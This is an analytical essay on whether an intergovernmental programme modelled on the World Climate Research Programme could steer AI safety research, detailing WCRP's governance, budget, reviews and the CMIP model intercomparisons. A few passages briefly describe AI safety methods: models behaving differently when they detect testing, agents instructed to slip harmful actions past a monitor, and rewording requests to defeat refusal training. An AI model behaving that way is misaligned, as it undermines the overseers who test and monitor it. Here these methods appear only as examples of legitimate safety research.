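# Could an intergovernmental coordinating programme steer AI safety research? The World Climate Research Programme as a test case

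## What is a coordinating programme, and what would steering mean?

The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) is an international body that has organised climate research since 1980. Universities, weather services and national laboratories, not WCRP itself, carry out the research, and national funding agencies pay for it. WCRP's best-known product is the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), a recurring comparison in which the world's climate modelling centres run the same experiments on their different models.

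AI safety research is technical work on understanding, measuring and reducing the risk that advanced AI systems cause serious harm. The field is much younger than climate research, companies do a large share of the work, and it has nothing quite like WCRP. Whether a body designed like WCRP could steer it depends partly on how that design works and partly on how strictly "steer" is defined.

### The climate programme

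Before WCRP existed, the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the International Council for Science had set up the Global Atmospheric Research Programme to coordinate atmospheric research, including the early work on human influence on climate. The push for a larger programme came in 1979, when the first World Climate Conference brought 350 specialists from 53 countries to Geneva, according to *The World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) celebrates its 40th anniversary* (Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer, 2019). WMO and the council then launched a World Climate Programme, with WCRP as its research branch. The International Science Council describes WCRP as the successor to the Global Atmospheric Research Programme. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer date WCRP from 1979, while WCRP itself counts from 1980. WCRP first set out to learn how far the climate can be predicted and how far people change it.

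WCRP has three sponsors. WMO is the United Nations agency for weather, climate and water. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission of UNESCO, which joined in 1993, is the UN's marine science body. The International Science Council, which succeeded the International Council for Science in 2018, is a non-governmental organisation whose members are scientific unions, academies and research councils, so "intergovernmental" describes WCRP only loosely. This mix of sponsors lets unlikely partners fund the same programme. WCRP's list of contributors for 2025 includes the Russian Academy of Science, the UK's Royal Society and a US government research programme, though the American grant had ended by the following spring.

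The Joint Scientific Committee, a group of up to 18 unpaid scientists, sets WCRP's scientific direction. Under WCRP's *Science and Implementation Plan* (2025), candidates nominate themselves and the three sponsors must agree on who is chosen. Members serve an initial four-year term and elect their own chair. WCRP's *Joint Scientific Committee (JSC) 2026* lists 16 current members from 14 countries, including the United States, China, India and Kenya.

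The committee approves the science plans of WCRP's projects, appoints the members of their steering groups and divides up the central budget. At its April 2026 meeting, it approved the ocean project's nominations for new members but put off a decision on two nominees from the water and energy project because of a lack of representation from the Global South (WCRP, 2026). The committee has real power over WCRP's own groups, but it can't tell a university what to study or a weather service which model to build.

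Six permanent core projects sit below the committee. Four cover the atmosphere, the ocean, ice and snow, and the exchange of water and energy. A fifth handles modelling and observations, including CMIP, and the sixth works on regional climate information for people who need it for planning. Each has a volunteer steering group and a project office that a country or research institution hosts and pays for. WCRP has hardly any staff of its own. When it advertised for three office directors in 2023, the jobs were in Qingdao, Montreal and Hamburg, and those directors formally report to their hosts. The central secretariat had four people in Geneva at the start of 2025, all WMO employees, plus a few based elsewhere on loan from national institutes.

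Volunteers do the rest, and WCRP says there are well over 5,000 of them. One volunteer, writing for the University of Reading (2022), described a four-day online meeting of about fifty scientists, made up of the committee and its guests. They were spread over so many time zones that one day began at 5 a.m. and another ended at 11 p.m. WCRP's core income is less than a million Swiss francs a year, so any pay the volunteers get for this work comes from their employers.

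### Three kinds of body

A coordinating programme is a body that organises research that others pay for and carry out. Its direct outputs are plans, shared experimental designs, data standards and meetings.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is an assessment body that reviews published research and reports to governments on what scientists know and how confident they are. It does not design or run experiments. It can point out gaps in the literature, which researchers may then fill, but each assessment can draw only on the research that exists at the time of writing.

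CERN, near Geneva, is a shared European laboratory for particle physics. Its member states jointly pay for accelerators that few of them would build alone, and CERN employs the engineers who run them. Physicists come from elsewhere to do experiments there. CERN controls research much more directly than WCRP does, because teams need its permission to use the accelerators.

Suppose governments want to know whether AI models behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. A body like the IPCC would read the existing papers and report how strong the evidence is. A body like CERN would hire researchers, buy computing power and run the study. A body like WCRP would find the ten groups already planning such a study and try to get them to use the same test.

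Most proposals for AI take the IPCC or CERN as their model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) sketched an expert commission like the IPCC and a safety research project like CERN, along with two other institutions that would set standards and spread access to AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) argued from the experience of climate change that a shared, science-based understanding of the risks should come before collective action. No published proposal seems to name WCRP as a model, though an obscure one may well exist, so the comparison here has no established debate to draw on.

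That gap is a bit odd, because in climate science the IPCC depends on WCRP. Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer describe CMIP's results as being at the core of the IPCC's reports. Somebody had to get the modelling centres to run comparable experiments before anyone could assess the results. Ho and colleagues expected their AI commission to struggle because there was so little research on advanced AI for it to assess, and copying the IPCC without a counterpart to WCRP does nothing about that shortage.

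Their worries about the CERN-like project were different. It might not get enough access to the companies' models, and it might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they were doing the most good. A coordinating programme leaves everyone in their present job, which mostly removes the worry about drawing researchers away, but the worry about access remains.

### AI safety research

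Ho and colleagues describe the field as work on reducing the risks of misuse and accidents that come from AI systems' own characteristics, such as dangerous abilities or unreliable behaviour. They include studies that measure those characteristics, training methods that reduce them, and protocols for deploying a system safely.

Measurement usually means an evaluation, which is a test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A tester might build a small computer network with no internet connection, tell the model to break into one of the machines, and record how often it succeeds and how much help it needs.

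Researchers who work on training try to change the model. For example, they might collect thousands of requests for help making a dangerous pathogen, mix them with innocent questions about biology, and train the model to refuse the requests and answer the questions. They then try to defeat this training by rewording the forbidden requests until the model answers one.

Researchers working on safe use take the model's faults as given and build safeguards around it. For example, a second, more trusted model might monitor every action an AI agent proposes and hold any suspicious ones until a person has reviewed them. To test this, researchers instruct the agent to try to get a harmful action past the monitor and count how often it succeeds.

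Safety work overlaps with ordinary product development. Training a model to follow instructions closely makes it less likely to do something nobody wanted, and also makes it a better product. This gain in general ability from safety research is called capability spillover, and it gives companies and governments a reason to keep some safety results to themselves.

Much AI safety research happens inside frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It is also done by university groups, non-profit organisations such as METR, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. Several of the government institutes belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December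 2025. What researchers outside the companies can do depends on their access to models. The strongest models are proprietary, so their developers keep the weights (the learned parameters that determine a model's behaviour) private. Outsiders may be able to send such a model prompts and read its replies, but they can rarely inspect its weights or training data. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and examine them directly.

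### What counts as steering

In the sense that matters for AI, a programme steers research if it changes which research people do, or how they do it, compared with what would have happened without the programme. A programme can do this to a greater or lesser degree. This sense is stricter than the one in WCRP's 2025 plan, where the Joint Scientific Committee is responsible for "overseeing and steering" all of the programme's science. Any committee with a mandate and an agenda steers in that looser sense.

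The weakest form of steering is a common agenda. Experts from many institutions agree on the most important questions and publish a list of them. A doctoral student may pick a topic from the list, and a research group may find it easier to explain why its work matters. But a list on its own doesn't change any research, and if it merely records what the leading groups were already doing, it hasn't steered them.

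A stronger degree of steering is to change the design of already-funded work. Suppose five organisations each plan to test whether AI models give useful help to a would-be bomb-maker. If each writes its own questions and scores the answers in its own way, nobody can tell whether a difference in results comes from the models or from the tests. If a programme gets them to share one set of questions and one scoring rule, they learn more for the same money. Oceanography provides a larger example. As Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer describe it, a handful of institutes used to organise research cruises on their own, with no global plan. The World Ocean Circulation Experiment, which became part of WCRP, set out to observe the Atlantic, Indian and Pacific oceans almost simultaneously over ten years.

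The strongest form of steering is moving money or people. A funding agency might open a programme on a subject it would otherwise have ignored, or a company might move twenty researchers from one problem to another. WCRP can't order either, but it can make them more likely. Its water and energy project had no money for research, but according to Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer, membership gave scientists a strong argument to put to their national funders.

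The test for every degree of steering is what the researchers would have done anyway. We can't observe what would have happened since the 1980s without WCRP, and people close to the programme disagree about it. Slingo, New and colleagues (2018), in *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, credited it with enabling "scientific advances that would not happen otherwise". WMO's *Review of the World Climate Research Programme* goes further, claiming that neither the climate scenarios behind the IPCC's assessments nor the Paris agreement that followed would have been possible without WCRP. Even in an article celebrating the programme's anniversary, Sommeria and Touzé-Peiffer concede that research institutes have their own science policies and that many recent advances could have happened without it.

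The concession deserves more weight than the praise because WMO sponsors WCRP and houses its staff, and the sponsors commissioned Slingo's panel, although the panel also criticised the programme quite sharply. The ocean experiment is also a less clear example of WCRP's influence than it looks. Oceanographers were about to launch it in the early 1980s when WCRP took it in. Their work changed how people studied the ocean, but it is unclear how much of that change was due to WCRP.

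WCRP's own measures of success also don't show whether it steers research. The measures in its 2025 plan include the number of peer-reviewed papers, workshop attendance, the skill of predictions and the programme's visibility among climate scientists. All of these could rise without WCRP changing any research plans. Better evidence would be a study that researchers redesigned after a common protocol came out, or a funder's call for proposals that cites the programme's agenda. Timing helps too, since the programme can't have caused a plan that predates it.

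This evidence would be harder to get in AI. Public agencies pay for most climate research, and their grants leave records, but a company's research plans are usually private. If a frontier developer adopts a common test that it was going to build anyway, it has an incentive to present this as cooperation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the programme changed what the developer did.

### What the climate design would have to do, and survive

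Three of WCRP's functions look like candidates for AI. The first is intercomparison, in which several groups run the same specified experiment and publish the results in a common format, so that others can trace the differences to their causes. This mainly changes how research is designed. The second is priority-setting, in which a committee picks the most important questions and hopes that researchers and funders follow. It starts as an agenda and is worthwhile only if funding or researchers eventually shift towards those questions. The third is data sharing, which affects research after a delay, because what one group releases today determines what other groups can study next year.

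Each of them would have to work under conditions that WCRP has mostly not faced. The most obvious is that so much of the research is done in private laboratories. WCRP has little practice dealing with companies. At the April 2026 meeting its leaders were still presenting terms of reference for contact with the private sector, under which no project may engage with a company until WMO has completed a check on reputational risk. Many participants found the procedure too onerous. The modelling project also had to ask what to do about steering group members from private firms, a question an AI programme would face at the outset.

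WCRP's planning cycle is also slow compared with AI development. It reviews its core projects' science plans every five years and its overall strategy every ten, while frontier AI developers release new models several times a year.

Security is a newer kind of problem. A simulation of future rainfall over India is safe to publish in full. Other researchers may need a step-by-step record of how an AI model broke into a computer network to check the finding, but publishing that record could also help attackers.

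Finding sponsors may be the hardest problem. WCRP had the advantage of an established UN agency to house it and an older research programme to inherit. But governments with strong AI industries see them as a source of national power, and Ho and colleagues warned that the geopolitical rewards of leading in AI could make states reluctant even to regulate it at home. A coordinating programme would ask more of those states than domestic regulation does, because it would need them to pay for its secretariat, host its offices and let their scientists sit on committees with their rivals.

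## How does the climate programme influence research it does not fund?

WCRP influences research mostly by writing plans that scientists want to join and national agencies are willing to pay for. It spends its own money largely on meetings, held in person or, since the latest budget cuts, by video call.

### From an idea to a national grant

The process starts with a problem that no country can study well alone, such as El Niño. Every few years the tropical Pacific warms and rainfall shifts across several continents, so a forecaster in Peru or Indonesia needs measurements from the whole width of the ocean. The Joint Scientific Committee looks for problems of this kind, sometimes by asking others. In 2011 WCRP asked for topics at a conference of more than 1,900 people. As Slingo and colleagues recount, the committee then announced six "Grand Challenges", on subjects such as melting ice and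 regional sea-level change.

A steering group then writes a science plan that sets out the question, the measurements or simulations that would answer it, and roughly who could supply them. This is probably the most important step, because it divides a global problem into pieces that one country can afford.

Scientists use the programme's plan to request money from their own countries' agencies. Each agency applies its usual rules and can refuse. If it agrees, it pays the grant directly to its own scientists rather than through the programme's Geneva office. Some plans attract funding more easily than others. Slingo and colleagues pointed to NASA's long support for the water and energy project, which produces global datasets, but they couldn't see how the US National Science Foundation would fund anything as broad as a Grand Challenge.

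WCRP pays for the meetings that coordinate this research, while other funders pay for the ships, satellites and supercomputers. For 2026, the Global Precipitation Experiment, a new project on rain and snow, asked WCRP for CHF 67,500. The draft budget allocated it CHF 20,000, for the first meeting of its organising groups.

When the process works, it can have substantial and lasting results. The sponsors' earlier *Review of the World Climate Research Programme (WCRP)*, by Baker, Dubi and colleagues (2009), credits WCRP's El Niño programme with making practical forecasts possible. Ocean agencies later adopted the programme's measuring techniques for routine use. But nobody is compelled to take part, so much depends on who leads the work. Slingo and colleagues found the Grand Challenge on clouds doing well under energetic leaders, while other Grand Challenges struggled to have any impact. Some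 scientists in the core projects saw the Grand Challenges as a distraction from more important work.

### What the participants gain

A scientist who joins the programme gets collaborators, other people's data and a recognised name to put on a grant application. The atmospheric project alone involved about 3,000 scientists in 2017. Researchers in poorer countries may gain the most, since they can use data they could not afford to collect.

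A national agency that pays for one part of a project can use the results of the whole project. If ten countries each send one ship, each country gets measurements from all ten. Slingo and colleagues also heard that agencies use WCRP's advice when they set their own priorities, and that WCRP had given countries a way to share their research products with the rest of the world.

WCRP's sponsors also benefit. The Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission told Slingo's panel that it draws important benefits from the programme, and the panel thought ocean research would risk duplication if the commission left. The IPCC gets coordinated research to assess. One of its co-chairs told the panel that only WCRP could support the international coordination of basic climate research.

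These benefits depend on the agencies knowing and caring what WCRP does, and often they haven't. Baker and colleagues reported that WCRP was little known in many countries, and that this had recently made it harder for scientists to get government money for WCRP-related research. By 2017 the funders had stopped attending committee meetings, though the National Science Foundation had once attended often. Slingo's panel heard that they stopped partly because they saw no strong link between the committee's decisions and the core projects' work.

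### The money

The World Climate Research Programme's *Financial Landscape And Opportunities* contains two forecasts of the next year's income, which the secretariat prepared for the committee's May 2025 meeting.

| Expected income for 2026 | Best case (CHF) | Worst case (CHF) |
|---|---|---|
| WMO | 320,000 | 208,000 |
| Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission | 23,000 | 23,000 |
| Voluntary contributions from countries | 150,000 | 150,000 |
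| US Global Change Research Program | 457,000 | 0 |
| **Total** | **950,000** | **381,000** |

Requests from WCRP's activities totalled CHF 1.24 million. The finance committee planned for the worst case, proposed to draw CHF 163,000 from the reserve, and calculated that it could meet about 38 per cent of the requests. Activities generally lost around two-thirds of their funding. Most core projects were to get CHF 40,000 to 45,000 each, and the Joint Scientific Committee gave up meeting in person for 2026.

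WCRP's April 2026 report records the loss of the American grant and a smaller contribution from WMO. New money from New Zealand helped, and the reserve was about 260,000 larger than expected, but the reserve cannot support the 2027 budget to the same extent. In the best-case forecast, nearly half of the income would have come from one country's grant.

These sums almost certainly leave out the secretariat's salaries. The budget has CHF 20,000 for temporary web support and CHF 19,000 for running the office, but no line for permanent staff. WMO seems to pay for them separately. Slingo and colleagues put its spending on staff posts at around CHF 1.5 million a year, though the figure may be lower now. The sums also leave out the project offices, which their hosts pay for, and the volunteers' time.

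Supporters of WCRP often compare its small budget with the cost of the research it coordinates. A 2019 article published by WMO claimed that the IPCC's sixth assessment would draw on more than US$4 billion of nationally funded research. Slingo's panel had already valued the national investment in one round of CMIP at over US$3 billion, counting scientists' time and supercomputing.

If WCRP spent CHF 950,000 a year on its activities and CHF 1.5 million a year on staff, coordination would cost about CHF 17 million over seven years, roughly one IPCC cycle. At one dollar to the franc, roughly the 2019 rate, that is a little over 0.4 per cent of the US$4 billion.

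Most of the US$4 billion would surely have been spent without WCRP, because weather services and universities have their own reasons to build climate models and study the oceans. WCRP's contribution is how much more the research was worth because people followed a common plan, which neither the article nor the reviews estimate. An improvement of only half a per cent would be worth US$20 million, which is more than the programme costs, although the time scientists spend in planning meetings should be counted too. WCRP could therefore be good value for money even if it has only a modest effect on what people study.

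### What the sponsors' reviews found

The sponsors have commissioned two reviews of WCRP since 2007. For the first, Baker's panel tried to find out what scientists, sponsors and users got from WCRP that they would not have had without it. This was the right question, but the panel's evidence was not really strong enough to answer it. The members read documents, interviewed people at a committee meeting and drew on a consultancy's earlier interviews with 85 stakeholders. Their own survey received 23 replies, including from the president of the International Mathematical Union and a past president of the International Union of Food Science and Technology, who were perhaps not well placed to judge what would have happened to climate research without WCRP. The panel sensibly reported only general trends from the survey.

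Slingo's seven-member panel worked from February to October 2017. It collected self-assessments from WCRP's director, core projects and working groups, and interviewed people it chose for their knowledge of WCRP and their dealings with it. Neither panel describes tracing a grant to a WCRP plan, or comparing WCRP's fields with similar fields without such a programme.

Both panels praised WCRP's coordination. Baker and colleagues thought the programme's greatest value was its international networking, and Slingo and colleagues found that scientists' engagement was still broad and strong.

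Baker and colleagues criticised WCRP, which in 2009 had a ten-year strategy but no clear priorities and no plan for carrying it out. They saw a "real risk" that the strategy would deliver only what the core projects were going to deliver by 2013 anyway, which would not count as steering under the strict definition. They also found no evidence that projects were stopping work to make room for shared activities. Frozen budgets had cut support for the secretariat by 30 per cent over ten years.

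By 2017 the strategy had expired without an up-to-date replacement, and WCRP was still struggling to end less important work. About 70 people attended that year's committee meeting, so many that the core projects had to report in parallel sessions. Some members told the panel that they made suggestions and nothing happened. The committee and the director had disagreed about whether the committee had a role in the budget, although the sponsors' agreement required the committee to prepare it.

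The review was just as critical of the sponsors. They had agreed in 1993 to pay equal shares into a joint fund, but WMO was now providing over 80 per cent of it. Senior people from the three organisations rarely met to discuss WCRP's direction.

Slingo's panel also checked what had become of the 2009 recommendations. It found that WCRP had done well at bringing in younger scientists and people from developing countries, and was still a leader in modelling, but that its priorities were still unclear. The secretariat's funding was worse than in 2009, and the panel found no evidence that the sponsors had begun the regular meetings Baker's panel had asked for.

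The response to the 2018 review has also been mixed. WCRP now has a strategy that runs to 2028. The panel wanted an implementation plan as soon as possible, but the sponsors had still not given final approval to one in May 2025, according to the World Climate Research Programme's *46th Session of the WCRP Joint Scientific Committee (JSC-46)* (2025). Scientists can now nominate themselves for the Joint Scientific Committee, much as the panel suggested. The panel also wanted three broad themes to replace the four old core projects, but WCRP has kept all four and added two. It called for a high-level governing board to make the sponsors take more responsibility. The committee's published decisions for 2025 and 2026 don't mention such a board, though one could still exist.

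The panel's request for more money has failed. In May 2025 the committee decided to set up a group to raise funds, but its April 2026 list of actions still included forming a fundraising team as soon as possible.

The recommendations that fared best mostly added something, such as a new strategy or new people. Most of those that required the sponsors to spend time and money, or an existing project to give way, made no progress.

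### Would the research have happened anyway?

Slingo and colleagues gave four main examples of work they believed could not have happened without the cooperation WCRP made possible: the World Ocean Circulation Experiment; TOGA-COARE, a large field campaign in the western tropical Pacific; the water and energy project's global datasets; and the CMIP archive of climate simulations.

It is hard to judge how much the ocean experiment depended on WCRP. Oceanographers came up with the idea, but they spent years planning it within WCRP before the main fieldwork began in 1990. The Pacific campaign needed joint planning because its ships and aircraft had to be in the same region at the same time, but a few large agencies could perhaps have done that planning themselves. The same is largely true of datasets that combine observations from different countries' satellites. CMIP is the most convincing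 case because its value comes from many centres running the same experiments, which separate national projects would not have done without coordination.

All four needed some form of international cooperation, but the reviews hardly discuss whether they needed WCRP in particular. A group of national laboratories might have set up something like CMIP, or the IPCC's need for simulations might have led to one. Baker and colleagues noted that the IPCC's needs drove the agenda of WCRP's modelling group and set its timetable. Some of WCRP's apparent influence may therefore come from governments wanting an assessment by a certain date.

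The reviews were also not fully independent of WCRP. The 2009 panel included people from the sponsoring organisations, and one member, Neville Smith, sat on both panels. Sergey Gulev, who helped to review WCRP in 2017, had been an officer of its committee in 2008. Slingo herself wrote the WMO article with the US$4 billion figure and the sweeping claim about the IPCC, so it can't count as independent support for her panel's conclusions.

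This makes the reviewers' criticisms more persuasive than their praise, but it doesn't make the reviewers wrong. Climate science is a small field, and anyone who understands WCRP has probably worked with it. A panel that wanted to flatter the programme would be unlikely to have described such weak governance.

The best evidence that WCRP steers research may be a complaint made to Slingo's panel that the priority given to CMIP had harmed other work, including seasonal prediction and the development of better climate models. If the complaint is right, WCRP's choices changed where modellers put their effort.

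Model development also shows the limits of this influence. One of WCRP's advisory councils counted 67 modelling projects across the programme and found that only a small fraction were about improving the models. The council concluded that, despite many efforts over the years, the subject still lacked the status it deserved. WCRP said repeatedly that this work mattered, but it couldn't get enough people to do it.

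There is little evidence that WCRP influences national budgets. Slingo and colleagues described its advice as a key input to funders' priorities, but they didn't name any call for proposals that resulted from it. Their account of the interviews mentions one person representing research funders, a co-chair of the Belmont Forum, a group of 26 funding agencies. WCRP has very likely changed how scientists designed and timed some large projects, and it has probably helped some of them to win grants. There is little sign that it has persuaded agencies to pay for subjects they didn't already want to support.

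We might learn more from the present cuts to WCRP's central funding. If the shared experiments and datasets continue much as before on a third of the money, meetings and planning grants mattered less than WCRP's supporters think. If projects start to diverge, the case for WCRP becomes much stronger. Cuts to national research budgets at the same time would make the result harder to interpret.

### What this influence rests on

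WCRP relies on public funders. A public agency can count a foreign scientist's use of the data it paid for as a success, and it can justify paying its own scientists to sit on an international committee. Having many agencies also helps, because a project can usually survive one refusal. WCRP's central budget never had that protection. The project offices don't have it either, and the committee's chair warned in 2025 that they can lose their funding at short notice.

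The work also has to produce results that scientists want to publish. WCRP's volunteers do not take part for the money, so they need to gain papers, data or a better reputation. The IPCC adds to the incentive, because research has to be published before it can influence an assessment. This may partly explain why model development, which can take years of coding and may lead to few papers, has done so badly.

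Pooling must also give people something they couldn't get by working alone. No country can measure the whole ocean by itself, and a centre with only one climate model can't find out where the world's models disagree. Scientists who can do a study well within their own country have little reason to take on international committee work. In Baker's survey, WCRP's impact seemed strongest on international and regional projects and weaker at the national scale.

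Finally, the sponsors need standing in nearly every country. WMO, which had 191 member states and territories in 2018, works with their weather services, and the International Science Council brings in academies and universities. Slingo and colleagues found that funders saw WCRP as independent and authoritative, and thought that having several sponsors kept any one organisation from controlling its agenda. The sponsors' standing matters much more than their money. The Oceanographic Commission's expected contribution for 2026 was only CHF 23,000, and in 2017 the International Science Council gave no money directly, though it helped to bring in national contributions. But because these organisations sponsor WCRP, a government can join one of its projects without appearing to sign up to another country's.

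## How does a climate model intercomparison work?

A climate model divides the atmosphere and ocean into a grid of boxes and uses the laws of physics to work out how air, water and heat move between them. Many important things, such as individual clouds, are much smaller than a box, so modellers represent them with approximate formulas. Different centres choose different formulas, so two credible models can predict different amounts of warming. If scientists run the same experiment on both models, they can measure the difference and start looking for its cause.

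### One experiment from question to answer

In the experiment known as abrupt-4xCO2, each centre instantly quadruples the carbon dioxide in its model's atmosphere, keeps it at that level and records how the climate responds. Nobody expects this to happen, but the experiment changes only carbon dioxide, whereas a realistic projection of the next century mixes its effects with those of air pollution and with guesses about future economies. Touzé-Peiffer, Barberousse and Le Treut (2020), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, point out that such realistic scenarios are of little use for understanding how the climate works.

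The experiment helps to show how the Earth system responds when an outside factor, such as extra carbon dioxide, disturbs its energy balance. This was the first of three questions that modellers chose for CMIP6, the project's sixth phase.

Each centre first runs a baseline simulation of several centuries with carbon dioxide at the pre-industrial level, about 280 parts per million, to see how much the simulated climate varies on its own. ACME, an American modelling project, planned a baseline of at least 500 simulated years and a second run, starting from year 101 of the baseline, with four times as much carbon dioxide. The two runs differ only in their carbon dioxide, so scientists can subtract one from the other to find the effect of the added carbon dioxide.

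At first the extra carbon dioxide traps heat, and the planet takes in more energy than it sends back to space. As the surface warms it radiates more, and the imbalance shrinks. If scientists plot the imbalance N against the warming T for each year of the run, the points fall roughly along a straight line:

N = F − λT

F is the initial imbalance, in watts per square metre, and λ (lambda) is the amount by which the imbalance shrinks for each degree of warming. The warming stops when N reaches zero, at T = F/λ.

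Suppose two models both start with an imbalance of 8 watts. In one, the imbalance shrinks by 1 watt per degree of warming, so the world ends up 8 degrees warmer. In the other, it shrinks by 1.6 watts per degree, so the warming stops at 5 degrees. Each doubling of carbon dioxide adds about the same imbalance, and a quadrupling is two doublings, so scientists halve these results to get 4 and 2.5 degrees per doubling. They call the warming per doubling the model's climate sensitivity.

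To help explain why λ differs between models, centres also report how much radiation would escape if the sky had no clouds. If the models' results match for a cloudless sky but differ once clouds are included, the difference probably comes from their formulas for clouds. In the late 1980s, an early comparison of 19 atmospheric models, called FANGIO, tested this by changing the temperature of the sea instead of the carbon dioxide. Durack, Taylor and colleagues (2025), in *The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP)*, report that it identified cloud feedbacks as the main reason the models differed in sensitivity.

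The comparison can't show which model is right, because nobody has ever observed a sudden quadrupling of carbon dioxide. To judge that, scientists need runs they can check against past observations. CMIP6 therefore had five core runs, which Eyring (2015) called its entry card: the baseline, the quadrupling, a run in which carbon dioxide grows by 1 per cent a year, a simulation of 1850 to 2014, and an atmosphere-only run using sea temperatures observed since 1979.

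The core runs add little work for modelling groups because, according to WMO's *Contributions to Climate Science of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project*, they are very likely the experiments that most groups use anyway. The core therefore probably has little effect on which experiments the groups run. It mainly gets them to use the same inputs and let others see the results.

Everything beyond the core is optional. CMIP6 had 23 endorsed sub-projects, each with its own experiments on a subject such as clouds or past climates. A sub-project could go ahead only if at least eight modelling centres committed to its most important runs (Eyring, 2020). This rule gives the centres a good deal of power, because a scientist with a question about clouds has to persuade eight of them to commit computer time to it before it can become part of CMIP.

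Every centre then converts its results to a common format. Near-surface air temperature, for example, has the same short name ("tas") and the same unit in every file, whatever the centre calls it internally. Without a common format, a researcher who wanted to compare thirty models would have to write thirty programs to read the results.

Most of the people who analyse the results did not build any of the models. In the 1970s and 1980s, the scientists who developed a model usually analysed its simulations themselves. Now an outsider can download the output, find that a model simulates too much rain over the Pacific, and publish a paper about it without asking the model's developers.

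### From one experiment to 322

Planning for the first project in the series, the Atmospheric Model Intercomparison Project (AMIP), began in 1989. In its single experiment, each group simulated the weather of 1979 to 1988 from the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. The US Department of Energy helped attract groups by letting 12 of them use a supercomputer at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory for free. Many groups had never before run their models for longer than one simulated year. Thirty-one groups, nearly the whole field, had taken part by 1995.

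Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues credit WCRP's Joint Scientific Committee with calling for the comparison and persuading the department to provide the computers. This looks like the kind of influence over a funder that WCRP's reviewers struggled to document. But the department can't have needed much persuading. It had paid for research on carbon dioxide since the early 1980s and started the first international comparison of global models in 1984, according to Durack and colleagues, many of whom have worked at Livermore.

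AMIP couldn't simulate climate change, because it took the temperature of the sea as given. CMIP added models in which the ocean and atmosphere affect each other, and it grew quickly. Durack and colleagues give these figures (no formal fourth phase took place):

| Phase | Planning began | Experiments | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIP1 | 1989 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
| CMIP1 | 1995 | 1 | about 1 gigabyte |
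| CMIP2 | 1997 | 2 | about 500 gigabytes |
| CMIP3 | 2003 | 12 | 39 terabytes |
| CMIP5 | 2008 | 37 | 1.5 petabytes |
| CMIP6 | 2013 | 322 | over 16 petabytes |

The number of participants has grown much less. Durack (2020) counted 52 modelling institutions from 26 countries in CMIP6, less than twice the number of groups in AMIP. Most of the growth therefore came from asking the same sort of centres to do more.

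Modelling groups haven't always been able to keep up with the requests. An extension of CMIP2 asked for many more variables and, where possible, daily data, but it collected only 12 complete sets of results. In CMIP5 many groups felt obliged to run everything. The organisers of CMIP6 responded by making all the sub-projects voluntary and moving the future emissions scenarios out of the core.

*An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the design of CMIP7, which includes a smaller group of experiments to support the next climate assessment. CMIP7's four research questions concern patterns of ocean warming, changing weather, tipping points, and the links between water, carbon and climate. The first simulations were under way by April 2026.

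### What CMIP changed, and what it cost

Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues argue that CMIP has changed what modelling groups work on. Each phase became an international event at which every group wanted to show the latest version of its global coupled model, a large model that combines atmosphere, ocean and ice. This pressured groups to develop these models at the expense of simpler ones, which are less realistic but often easier to understand.

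If they are right, this is a fairly strong form of steering, because CMIP influenced how modellers spent their time without paying their salaries. Their account also fits the complaint Slingo's panel heard that CMIP was crowding out seasonal prediction and model development. They add that CMIP5 took so much computing and staff time that it blocked other research in the modelling centres, citing a paper by CMIP's own organisers, who had little reason to exaggerate the problem.

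CMIP probably affected modellers' priorities, but nobody has shown by how much. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues did not count staff or compare budgets before and after CMIP. They acknowledge that scientists already commonly considered the big coupled models the best in the late 1990s, when CMIP was only a few years old, and they claim only that CMIP reinforced this trend. Faster computers and the IPCC's need for projections would have pushed the field the same way.

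They also describe problems with how people use the results. They classified 280 papers based on CMIP5, from six leading journals, using their titles and abstracts. Of these, 125 explored future climate change, 86 compared the models with observations and 98 tried to interpret the models' results, with some papers in more than one group. None of the 98 looked in detail at the approximate formulas inside the models. They compared the models' outputs without investigating which part of a model had produced them.

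In their view, this has opened a gap between the people who build models and those who use them. AMIP's founders had hoped that comparing models would show developers what to fix, but developers almost never use CMIP results to guide such improvements. Touzé-Peiffer and colleagues conclude that CMIP made climate research more efficient, because centres no longer had to design their own protocols and data formats. They are much less sure that it made the research more effective, meaning better suited to finding out how the climate works.

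The way they chose the 280 papers may exaggerate the gap. They left out papers that used only one or two models, and they say those are the studies in which researchers usually do examine how a model works internally. Understanding one model well takes years, so a study of thirty will almost inevitably cover each in less depth. The worry is still reasonable, because an intercomparison can be very good at finding differences between models even when nobody has the time or knowledge to explain them.

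### When companies enter

Public laboratories and universities built nearly all the models in CMIP. A newer project, the AI weather and climate model intercomparison project (AIMIP), gives some idea of what happens when companies take part. It compares models that learn the behaviour of the atmosphere mainly from past data instead of calculating all of it from physical laws. Researchers at two European public institutes proposed the project in late 2024, and the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in Seattle has led the work. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) reported the first results.

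Six groups submitted eight models. Two companies, Google Research and NVIDIA, took part, and NVIDIA also submitted a joint entry with the University of Washington. The other groups were Ai2, the University of Maryland and the ArchesWeather group, which includes researchers from Google DeepMind and the French institute INRIA.

AIMIP copied AMIP's design. Every model had to simulate the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024, using the same observed sea temperatures and sea ice. Groups could build their models however they liked but train them only on data from 1979 to 2014, so that the final decade would serve as a test. The data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecasting model. Each group ran its simulation five times and supplied the results in CMIP's format.

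The rules also barred entrants from giving their models the carbon dioxide concentration. Because it has risen steadily for decades, a model could use it to identify the year and memorise when each big El Niño happened.

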